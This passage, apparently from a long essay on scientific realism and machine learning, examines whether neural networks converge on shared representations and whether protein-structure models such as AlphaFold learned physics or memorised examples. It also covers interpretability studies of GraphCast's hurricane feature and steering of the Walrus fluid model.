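To measure this, Edamadaka and colleagues took each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and found its rank among the structure's neighbours in another. With 1,000 structures, an average rank of 5 gives a score of 2 × 5/1,000 = 0.01, so knowing the first model's neighbours gives almost complete information about the second's. If the models were unrelated, the average rank would be about 500 and the score about 1. On unfamiliar molecules, most pairs of models had low scores in both directions.

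The models agree, it seems, because they all left out the same things. If every network recorded only the number of atoms in a molecule, the networks would agree perfectly but contain almost no chemical information. On these molecules, models with the same architecture resembled each other most, whereas on familiar materials training data had mattered more. So agreement is evidence of real structure only where the models also predict well. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models don't yet encode a truly universal structure.

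*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) found larger differences even among models meant to cover all of chemistry, which organized the chemical elements and compounds in distinct ways. After further training on new data, a model's representation still depended strongly on its original training.

### How much agreement is left after correction

Two networks can look alike by chance, and larger networks are more likely to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. Some similarity measures produce higher scores when the networks' internal representations are longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more layers that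 could match by chance.

They corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring the similarity again. If a high score among the shuffled results is 0.25 and the real score is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2. With the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed at about 0.87 on CKNNA. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

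This favours the result from Edamadaka and colleagues, because they relied mostly on CKNNA and didn't search for the best layer. With 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, two unrelated models would share only about one neighbour in 2,000 by chance.

But sharing neighbours is a weak kind of agreement. Suppose one network places three materials at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 300. Each material has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, even though the third is much farther from the others in the second network. Neighbours alone therefore can't determine the exact quantities that a law like Newton's depends on.

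Agreement can also nearly disappear when models are compared on more items. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between pictures and captions with a larger set. The overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With so many pictures, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, which suggests that pictures and text share broad categories but not fine detail.

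Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these disputes arise partly because researchers use stricter or looser tests of agreement. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer together when drawn from 15 million items than from 1,024, so at least part of the drop comes from using a stricter test. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove a trend in overall similarity. They think we still don't know whether networks converge on more than which items are neighbours.

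*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper's evidence for larger-scale agreement comes from connecting all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then comparing those links across models. But they found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this is mostly further evidence that the models agree about nearest neighbours.

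Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same structure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that if we allow enough ways of transforming one representation into another, any two can be made to match on a limited set of examples. This problem is close to Newman's objection to structural realism. CKNNA avoids it because it doesn't fit a transformation between the networks.

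Untrained networks are another useful comparison. On the measure of overall similarity, not CKNNA, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Training had made the models less alike, so their shared architecture accounted for much of the original similarity. Edamadaka and colleagues included a random baseline, but comparing their models with an untrained copy of each architecture would be a stricter test.

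### Letting networks choose their own mechanics

Comparing neighbours shows whether two networks are alike, but not what either has learned. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built networks whose theories they could write down. Each network takes an object's position x and velocity y and computes a single number, S. It then differentiates S to produce 172 candidate terms and predicts the object's acceleration as a weighted sum of them.

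Physicists have two standard recipes that fit this design. Let T be the kinetic energy and V the potential energy, and let subscripts stand for derivatives, so that Sₓ is how fast S changes with x. The Hamiltonian recipe uses

S = T + V, acceleration = −Sₓ

and the Lagrangian recipe uses

S = T − V, acceleration = (Sₓ − Sₓᵧy)/Sᵧᵧ

For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, T = ½y² and V = ½x². Both recipes then give an acceleration of −x.

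When Fu and colleagues trained a network on the spring, about 42 of the 172 terms had significant weights, although one would have been enough. Most of them were redundant. If Sₓₓ is always 2, for example, the term Sₓₓx equals 2x, and the network can divide the same answer among many such terms.

Fu and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks learned quite different weights, but the main pattern in their terms was strongly correlated, and the researchers concluded that the networks agreed. This is weaker evidence of shared internal structure than it sounds. By their own account, the main pattern mostly matched the correct acceleration for the simpler systems, and networks that all predict the acceleration well would agree on that anyway.

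Next, they trained 1,000 networks on up to six systems, adding them one at a time. Each network could learn a separate S for each system but had to use the same weights for the 172 terms. As the systems became more varied, the networks used fewer terms. When trained on just the spring or just the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned an S that looked like a Hamiltonian. After training on harder systems, such as a spring that moves close to the speed of light, the networks shifted towards Lagrangians.

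We can see why by working out the fast spring's acceleration. In units where the mass, the stiffness and the speed of light are all 1, the correct acceleration at position x and velocity y is −x(1 − y²)^1.5. At x = 1 and y = 0.6, this is −0.512. The Lagrangian recipe gives the same value, but the Hamiltonian one gives −1. The Hamiltonian describes the spring correctly only when its input is momentum, which is not proportional to velocity at high speeds. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of inputs ruled out an accurate Hamiltonian, which makes the shift less surprising.

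The networks' tendency toward Lagrangians shows that varied data can rule out theories that fit one system by accident, which supports the idea that doing more tasks leaves fewer workable representations. It doesn't show that nature is Lagrangian rather than Hamiltonian. The networks also had the same design and data, so they were much less independent than Perrin's methods.

### When one hidden variable must contain another

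In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when agreement is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure she can calculate her variable, Λ, from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

Both agents' variables must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that they explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common:

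P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once we know Λ, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. Alice's variable must also satisfy redundancy, which means we can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is called a "natural latent".

The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motions in one portion are almost no help in predicting those in a distant one. The speed of a ball rolling without friction could be another. Suppose we film the ball briefly at two places on a track. We can measure its speed from either clip, and once we know the speed, the measurement errors in one clip give us no information about the other. The ball's mass isn't a natural latent here, because we can't work it out from either clip.

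Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can always calculate it from Bob's. Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's variable is part of that information. They also proved that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since either satisfies mediation. Alice must therefore be able to calculate her variable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

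The theorem still gives a useful limit on the disagreement if mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, but it assumes that the two agents' predictions match. Natural latents also don't always exist, and a trained network need not contain a variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents often, but they offer this only as an intuition.

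A realist could use the theorem to explain why independent networks might all represent temperature, but the theorem applies to whatever produced the observations, which may be a computer program rather than nature. Suppose the observations come from a simulation with an unknown setting that affects every result. If either half of the data is enough to work out the setting, and the halves have nothing else in common, then the setting is a natural latent. Every network that explains the link between the halves would have to represent it.

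### Shared structure or shared mistakes

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For most interatomic potentials, those observations are the results of DFT calculations. Nearly all the potentials for inorganic materials that Edamadaka and colleagues list learned from calculations using PBE, an approximation within DFT, or a close variant of it. If PBE treats some bond incorrectly, networks that accurately reproduce its results should converge on the same mistake.

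MACE-OFF, the accurate model that disagreed with the others, was trained on data from a different approximation, and on molecules instead of inorganic materials. We can't tell which difference mattered, so the disagreement doesn't show that the other models had converged on PBE's errors.

The string-based models are better evidence against this objection, because the specialized ones were trained on databases of molecules and not on DFT energies. Whatever they share with the interatomic potentials is unlikely to be an error in DFT, but it may be something we already knew. The strings encode which atoms are bonded to which, and Edamadaka and colleagues point out that this is most of the relevant information for the small molecules they used. The agreement therefore supports the reality of chemical bonds, which chemists already had plenty of evidence for, more than it supports the reality of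 any new variable.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks represent things in similar ways, but argues that the further claim about a Platonic reality is unmotivated. For scientific models, experiments could help settle whether that claim is justified. Researchers could calculate energies for the same materials with two methods that make different errors, and train several architectures on each set of results. If the networks' hidden variables reflect the materials, networks trained on different methods should have representations about as similar as those of networks trained on the same method. If the variables reflect the simulations, the networks should fall into two groups, one for each method.

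Both methods might still share an error, so the test also needs measurements. Researchers could train a probe to read a property such as stiffness, using materials for which both calculations match experiment, and then apply it to materials for which neither does. Suppose a crystal has a measured stiffness of 100, but one method predicts 110 and the other 94. If the probe reads about 110 from networks trained on the first method and 94 from those trained on the second, each group has learned the simulation it was trained on. If it reads about 100 from both groups, and for many such crystals, it would be hard to explain their agreement as a shared mistake.

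## Have protein models learned physics or remembered examples?

Networks trained on the same simulation may share its mistakes. AlphaFold 2 mostly avoids that problem because it learned from protein structures biologists had measured, along with some of its own confident predictions. But a network trained on most of the known structures might predict well either by recalling similar ones or because it has learned something about the forces that fold a protein.

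We can believe a predicted structure without settling this question, because biologists can check the structure by experiment. The dispute is about what the network computes to get from the sequence to the structure, and the no-miracles argument doesn't resolve it.

### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the chain folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of a shape with the number of ways its atoms can be arranged. There are far too many possible shapes for a program to find this one by calculating the free energy of each.

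*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. The alignment contains evolutionary evidence about which parts of the protein touch. Suppose positions 10 and 40 touch in the folded protein, and opposite charges hold them together. If a mutation changes the charge at position 10, natural selection may favour a change at position 40 that restores the attraction. Biologists call this co-evolution, and it produces a correlation between the two positions across the related sequences. Suppose position 10 is positive in half of 1,000 relatives and position 40 is negative in half. If the positions varied independently, we would expect both in about 250 relatives. Finding both in 450 suggests that the positions touch.

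The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 10,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers about how the two are related. Over 48 blocks of layers, the network updates the table from the alignment and the alignment from the table. The final part of the network, the structure module, starts with every amino acid at the same point and uses the table to move and rotate them into a structure. The network then feeds the result back in and repeats the process, which is called recycling.

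To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each block to turn its output into a structure. For a protein called LmrP, the final structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged large pieces of the structure over many layers before it reached a good one. This looks like a search, but it doesn't show what guides it.

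CASP14, the 2020 round of a structure-prediction competition, tested predictions against newly solved, unpublished structures. AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reports that ESMFold2, which the biomedical institute Biohub released in May 2026, outperforms AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together. At the 2026 CASP competition in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in predicting single proteins. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that the team's system adds further evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side, and scores the candidate structures to choose the best. Evolutionary data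 and the ability to tell good structures from bad ones therefore still matter at the top of the field.

### Scoring structures without relatives

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 helps only a little. Jumper and colleagues suggested that the network needs these sequences to find roughly the right structure, but not to refine it.

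Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, developed this into the hypothesis that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy landscape, in which each location is a possible shape and the height is its energy. A walker who always goes downhill will end up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. They proposed that co-evolution puts AlphaFold in the right valley, and the later layers go downhill from there.

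If this is right, AlphaFold should be able to judge a structure without any related sequences. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, but removed the candidate's own sequence and most of its side chains so that AlphaFold couldn't use them to infer the answer. They scored each candidate by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence measures by the candidate's similarity to AlphaFold's output. They ranked thousands of candidates for each of 133 proteins this way and compared the rankings with the candidates' true accuracy.

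| Method | Rank correlation with true accuracy | Average accuracy of the top choice (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, no related sequences | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold could identify good structures for these proteins that it couldn't find itself. When it was given neither related sequences nor a candidate structure, its predictions had an average accuracy of only 0.408.

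Memory of the right answers can't explain all of this. Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on CASP14 proteins, whose structures came out after the cutoff for AlphaFold's training data, and AlphaFold beat every ranking method that had entered the competition. Its score also depends on how well the sequence and the shape fit together, so it can't be measuring only how much the shape looks like a typical protein. When they ran the method in reverse, searching for a sequence that suits a given backbone, it recovered 29.1% of the natural amino acids, about as many as energy-based design methods do. Guessing among the 20 kinds would recover about 5%.

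That is good evidence that AlphaFold has learned a general score, but weaker evidence that the score is an energy in the physicist's sense. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean a function that has its optimum near the true structure and generally tracks how likely the protein is to take a given shape. They say explicitly that they don't mean a literal free energy. A network could compute such a function from the local shapes that similar stretches of sequence take in known proteins, without representing any forces.

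More recent support comes from *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026). As Mehta weakened and slightly blurred AlphaFold 2's weights in more and more blocks, the contacts in the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small protein, broke in the same order as in folding experiments. Random changes of the same size produced broken chains instead, so the order depends on something in the trained weights.

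As an intervention, this is more informative than a probe, but Mehta tested only three proteins. The order could also have a less physical explanation. If evolution has best conserved the most stable contacts, a network that learned contacts from sequence statistics might lose those last too. For KaiB, a protein with two different folds, the method did not recover the fold that AlphaFold normally misses. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed structure, five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 gave five different landscapes.

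### Destroying a binding site

AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the combined structure of a protein and a small molecule bound to it, such as a drug. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether co-folding models respond to changes that should stop a molecule from binding. It used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positive amino acids help hold it in place. The researchers altered the 11 amino acids around ATP in three ways and ran four models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

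| Change to the binding site | ATP bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% of the time | All placed ATP in the site |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All kept ATP in nearly the same position |
| All 11 replaced by bulky phenylalanine | 0% | Some shifted ATP, but all favoured the old site; several structures had overlapping atoms |
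| Each replaced by an amino acid with very different properties | 0% | ATP stayed in the site; several structures had overlapping atoms |

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues also tested MEK1, which was not. Three of the four models still put MEK1's drug-like molecule in almost the same place after every change. Across 285 other complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of its correct placements whichever way the researchers destroyed the site. Masters and colleagues conclude that these models do not work as robust physics-based systems.

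The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because ATP also stayed in the site much of the time in the simulation. Co-folding models also have to put the molecule somewhere, because they learn from complexes in which it is bound and can't output "it doesn't bind". If no good site exists, the old one may be the least bad guess. But the overlapping atoms are still errors, because they are physically impossible wherever the molecule belongs.

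The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which weakens its bonds to the protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, although the simulation still had it bound 81% of the time. When the team replaced ATP's negative groups with more and more positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule away. So the models' outputs depend on charge and size to some extent, but not reliably.

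Masters and colleagues suggest an explanation for the failures. After 11 mutations, a database search will probably still return the same related sequences and structures. Most of the network's input is therefore unchanged and comes from proteins with intact binding sites. If so, the network may still have a physical score that the evolutionary evidence outweighs. Repeating the test without related sequences, which Roney and Ovchinnikov also left out of their test, would help to show whether it does.

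Tests of newer models have mostly found the same weakness. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 are similarly limited in predicting how a mutation deforms a protein, especially when the deformation is large. *BoltzOmics* compared Boltz-2's predictions of how strongly drugs bind with experimental data, and found a correlation of about 0.75 for normal proteins but only 0.48–0.60 for mutants. For methods that fit a drug into a structure using a scoring function, the correlation fell less, from 0.45–0.50 to 0.36–0.40. Boltz-2 was still more accurate on the mutants, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants predictions.

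*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that four co-folding methods were all more accurate on complexes that resemble their training data. The drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs (2026) has since announced IsoDDE, a model that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the complexes in that benchmark that least resemble the training data. It also predicts binding strength more accurately than the leading physics-based methods, without needing an experimental structure. Given only the sequence of the protein cereblon, it located a hidden binding pocket that experimenters had recently discovered.

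These results are evidence that such models can do more than recall whole structures. They don't show whether IsoDDE calculates anything like a force, because a model could also do well on unfamiliar complexes by combining familiar fragments in new ways.

### One sequence, two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, for example when they bind to another molecule. A good energy function should give both folds a low energy, whereas a network that mainly remembers structures should do well only on folds in its training data.

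*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 fold-switching proteins, which can each take two different folds. Nearly all of them were probably in the training data. The study generated more than 280,000 structures using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods designed to make its predictions more varied. These structures included both folds for only 32 of the 92 proteins (35%). For seven proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 more structures included the alternative fold of only one. Five of those seven were relatives of a single protein, RfaH, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

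They also used AlphaFold to rank the two folds of each protein by energy, a kind of ranking it had done very well in Roney and Ovchinnikov's test. It picked the more stable fold 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is the most direct evidence against AlphaFold having learned a free energy, but the test is unusually hard. The two folds may differ only slightly in energy, while most of the candidate structures in the earlier test were wrong. A score could be accurate enough to reject bad structures but too crude to choose between two good ones. Running Rosetta's energy function on the same pairs would show how hard the choice is.

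The protein RfaH shows more clearly what the network does. One end of it, the C-terminal domain, forms helices when the protein is resting and flat sheets when it is active. Chakravarty and colleagues ran ColabFold, a faster implementation of AlphaFold 2, on the whole protein. The first pass, which depends mostly on co-evolution, predicted sheets. Recycling then turned them into helices.

Taken alone, this fits the learned-energy hypothesis rather well, because the helical form is the more stable one. Co-evolution might have led the network to one energy minimum, and recycling might have moved it to a deeper one. But when experimenters make the C-terminal domain on its own, it forms sheets. Given only that domain's sequence, without related sequences or recycling, ColabFold predicted helices all 25 times. An accurate energy function should have favoured sheets. The helical structure was probably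 in the training data, and Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that the network had memorized it.

Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful about what AlphaFold can do with fold switchers. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* introduced AF-Cluster, which sorts a protein's relatives into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold on each group. The idea is that different groups may carry co-evolutionary evidence for different folds. AF-Cluster was the most successful method in the test of 92 proteins, though it found both folds for only 18.

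Critics of AF-Cluster doubt that it works for the reason its inventors gave. Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, found that picking related sequences at random worked better than grouping them. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* looked at Mad2, another fold switcher. 60% of predictions came close to one of Mad2's two folds when the network was given AF-Cluster's group of four sequences, and at least 90% did when it was given any one of those sequences alone. Since a single sequence contains no co-evolution, the information about the fold must have been in the network already.

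An obvious test for memorization is to remove one of the two folds from the training data. CFold has the same design as AlphaFold 2 but was trained on fewer structures. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), it predicted 57% of alternative conformations correctly, so a network of this kind can sometimes predict a fold that wasn't in its training data. But Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold on eight fold switchers and reached the conclusion in their title, *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*. The 2026 review adds that SimpleFold, a newer model from Apple that doesn't use related sequences, misses the alternative folds of KaiB and Mad2.

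### What a protein language model stores

Protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids, can predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone, without related sequences. They might therefore seem to have learned the physics of folding.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, studied ESM-2, the language model behind the structure-prediction program ESMFold. They began with 18 shortened proteins, each missing a piece from the middle of a folded region. One was myoglobin without two of its helices. ESMFold, AlphaFold 2 and a third program all predicted that the rest of each protein would keep its usual shape, to within about 1 ångström. That would leave a large water-repelling patch exposed, which is physically implausible. The predictions are therefore suspicious, but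 they haven't been shown to be wrong, because nobody has measured the real structures of these shortened proteins.

Zhang and colleagues tested what ESM-2 had learned instead by changing each amino acid in a sequence to every other kind and recording how the predictions changed at all other positions. If changing position 10 strongly affects the prediction at position 40, the network links the two. In 1,431 proteins, 80% of the strongest long-range links were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model fitted to each protein's relatives. The links in larger versions of ESM-2 also resembled those in the statistical model more closely. ESM-2 seems to store in its weights the sort of information that AlphaFold 2 gets from an alignment.

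They then tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs in order to predict a contact. They hid everything except two touching segments of 11 amino acids, and gradually revealed the rest. Revealing the segments' neighbours was two and a half to three times as effective as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. The prediction often changed suddenly. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, ESM-2 didn't predict a contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14.

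We should expect a jump like that if the network matches a stretch of sequence to a stored pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of short motifs that tend to touch, and doesn't need to identify the whole protein. They can't completely rule out that it has also learned whole folds.

They support this with an estimate of how many numbers the network would have to store. Take 20,000 protein families with 256 positions each, and 20 × 20 combinations of amino acids for every pair of positions. Counting each pair once, that makes

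20,000 × (256² / 2) × 400 ≈ 262 billion numbers

If each position has only four contacts worth storing, and every contact involves two positions, the total falls to

20,000 × (256 × 4 / 2) × 400 ≈ 4 billion

ESM-2 stops improving much at about 3 billion weights. The match is suggestive, but a network doesn't need exactly one weight for each number it stores.

A network that had stored pairs of motifs could combine them into structures nobody has seen, while one that had stored only whole structures would be useless for a protein unlike any of them. ESMFold2 also depends on a language model, and Biohub describes it as translating evolutionary patterns into three-dimensional structures. Its developers used it to design new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and many of these proteins worked in the laboratory. According to Scientific American, the biologist Martin Steinegger's biggest question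 is how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from known ones, since the first ESMFold wasn't especially good at unusual structures.

### Whether co-evolution is a real variable

If Zhang and colleagues are right, ESM-2 contains and uses a variable, co-evolution, that isn't a force or an energy. Co-evolution is still a real variable in the sense that it doesn't depend on the network. We can count how often two amino acids occur together in a family of proteins, and the count would be the same if nobody had ever built a neural network.

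Co-evolution is a property of a protein family rather than of any one molecule. A protein in a test tube would fold the same way even if all its relatives had died out without a trace. So co-evolution can't explain why that particular molecule folds as it does. The Keplerian orbit network has a similar limitation, since the ellipse is a consequence of gravity and not its cause, but the ellipse does at least describe the individual planet's orbit.

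Contacts between amino acids affected which mutations survived, and this left a pattern of co-evolution in the sequences that a network can use to infer the contacts. The inference is reliable for natural proteins because the physical forces that hold a protein together also influenced its evolution. When Masters and colleagues filled a binding site with phenylalanine, they changed the forces without changing the evolutionary record. A network that relies on that record should fail in such cases.

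The pattern also reflects more than contacts. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, trained a simpler network on protein families and found features related to structure, function and common ancestry. Even calling the pattern "evolutionary" may be too strong. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that these models capture which amino acids are likely in a given context, which differs from working out how a set of proteins descended from one another. A realist should therefore believe that ESM-2 has found real regularities in protein sequences, but be more careful about what to call them.

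### Predictions that would separate the accounts

The most useful experiments would vary the physics while holding the evolutionary evidence constant. Researchers could pick pairs of mutations that occur at the same position and are equally rare among a protein's relatives, but where simulations predict that one is harmless and the other makes the protein fall apart. They could then make both versions in the laboratory. If a network's scores reliably separated the harmful mutations from the harmless ones, the result would be hard to explain with family statistics.

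Fold switchers allow a more exact test. If a protein is at equilibrium between folds A and B, then

(amount of A) / (amount of B) = exp(−ΔG / RT)

where ΔG is the free energy of A minus that of B, T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature, a ΔG of −1.4 kilocalories per mole means about ten molecules in fold A for every one in fold B. Experimenters could measure this ratio for many variants of many proteins and compare it with the difference between a network's scores for the two folds. If the score is a free energy, one conversion factor should work for all of them. A score that only measures how familiar a fold is would have no reason to pass.

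Temperature is a harder case because AlphaFold 2 has no input for it. The designed protein Sa1 has one fold when warm and another when cold, but AlphaFold 2 receives the same sequence either way. At best, it could represent the protein's energy under some typical condition.

Researchers could also test proteins designed from scratch, with no natural relatives. A physical energy would apply equally well to them, while a network that relies on co-evolution should become less accurate as their sequences get further from natural ones. IsoDDE would be especially interesting to test because it is accurate on unfamiliar complexes. But it is proprietary, and according to Scientific American the company's technical report gives little idea of how it works, so outside researchers can't yet examine its internal workings.

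## When interpretability finds a known variable inside a model

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on the internal representation of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model with 36.7 million weights. They then searched the resulting features for known weather phenomena. Hurricanes and sea ice certainly exist, so for now we can focus on whether the network represents and uses them.

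### A hurricane feature in GraphCast

GraphCast does its main calculations on a global mesh of 40,962 points. At each point it keeps a list of 512 numbers, which it updates over 16 layers. MacMillan and Ouellette recorded the lists at the eighth layer for 40 years of past weather. Their main autoencoder had a dictionary of 4,096 features and rebuilt each list from at most 32 of them.

They then looked for the single feature that best detects tropical cyclones, using maps on which people had marked the cyclones by hand. They scored each feature by

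F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of its alarms that are correct and R is the share of cyclone points it finds. The best feature scored 0.48, and the best of the 512 original numbers scored 0.01.

An F1 score of 0.48 is better than it sounds, because only about one point in 10,000 lay inside a cyclone. Suppose 100 points in a million do. A detector that finds 90 of them but also flags 1% of the other points raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its F1 is about 0.02. A detector that finds 48 and raises 52 false alarms scores 0.48. MacMillan and Ouellette's feature also followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

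The autoencoder didn't always help this much. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, one of the original numbers scored 0.30 and beat the best feature from one of the autoencoders. For atmospheric blocking, a stalled pressure pattern that obstructs the usual movement of weather systems, no feature scored above 0.1.

Two other features rose and fell over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. This is perhaps the most interesting result for a realist, because sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers it from the weather, but acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. Many other things also follow the seasons, so a better test would subtract the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features are weaker in years with unusually little ice.

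They also changed the cyclone feature during a forecast. The forecast started on 28 August 2021, as Ida was beginning to strengthen rapidly, and they raised or lowered the feature by 5%, 10% or 50% at every six-hour step for ten days. Increasing it gave a storm with stronger winds and lower pressure, and decreasing it gave a weaker one. The storm kept roughly the same path and faded after landfall, except that the largest increase made it grow out of control.

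The feature might still be a superficial detector that responds to any strongly rotating air at certain latitudes. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, we should find approximately

g × ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

The left side is the inward push from the pressure gradient, where g is the strength of gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the eye. The right side depends on v, the speed of the wind around the eye, and f, which varies with latitude. If the wind blows at 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from Ida's eye, the right side is about 0.053 metres per second squared. At 60 metres per second it is about 0.076, so the pressure gradient has to be about 43% steeper. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure changed together in this way.

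That is impressive for an edit to one feature, but the later layers may be partly responsible. GraphCast has eight more layers after the edit, all trained to produce realistic weather, so they might turn a crude change into a consistent storm. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether they were testing the network's concept of a cyclone or its ability to repair itself. Either way, changing the feature changes the strength of the predicted storm.

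### Steering a model of fluids

Walrus, from the research group Polymathic AI, has 1.3 billion weights and learned from simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, ran it on shear flows, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. Some of these flows had vortices and others were smooth. They averaged the network's internal representation over each group and took the difference:

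Δ = average with vortices − average without vortices

They then added multiples of Δ to the internal representation in new simulations, or subtracted them.

Subtracting Δ removed vortices. This is fairly weak evidence, because Walrus predicts how the flow will change at each step, and an edit that only erased the predicted changes would also leave a smooth flow smooth. Adding Δ created vortices in a flow that had none, which is much stronger evidence. Fear and colleagues found a similar direction for diffusion, using simulations with the same viscosity and a fiftyfold difference in diffusion, and adding it blurred the boundary between layers. They also found one for speed, using simulations sampled at different frame rates, and adding it made a vortex form earlier.

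The directions also worked in systems they didn't come from. In a simulation of two gases, the speed direction made shock waves travel faster, and the vortex direction produced more rotation along the shock fronts, where physicists would expect it. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, the vortex direction turned drifting spots into spirals. That simulation contains no moving fluid, so it has no physical vortices. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation or spiralling. If so, "vorticity" was too narrow a label, even though the steering experiments on fluids supported it.

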